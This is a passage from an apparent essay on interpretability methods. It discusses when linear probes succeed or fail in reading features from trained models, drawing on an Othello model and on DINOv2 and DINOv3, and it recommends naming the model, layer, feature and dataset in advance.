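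A reading may also fail because the researcher tested for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. But if researchers can always redefine the concept after a failure, the hypothesis cannot be refuted. They can prevent this by naming the model, layer, feature and dataset in advance, as Lee and colleagues advise.

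Each claim about a feature needs its own evidence, so a counterexample such as hue doesn't discredit a filter for "boat". Lee and colleagues' table of counterexamples includes handwritten digits in DINOv2 alongside many successful linear readings of other features in language models.

The experiments that challenge linear readings also partly support them. Training increased the variance that positions explain in DINOv3 about eightfold, and the trained network kept its advantage over the untrained one when the drawing style changed. Random features alone don't explain either result. Someone who just wants to find boats in photographs similar to the training images needs only the first claim, which held-out accuracy tests directly.
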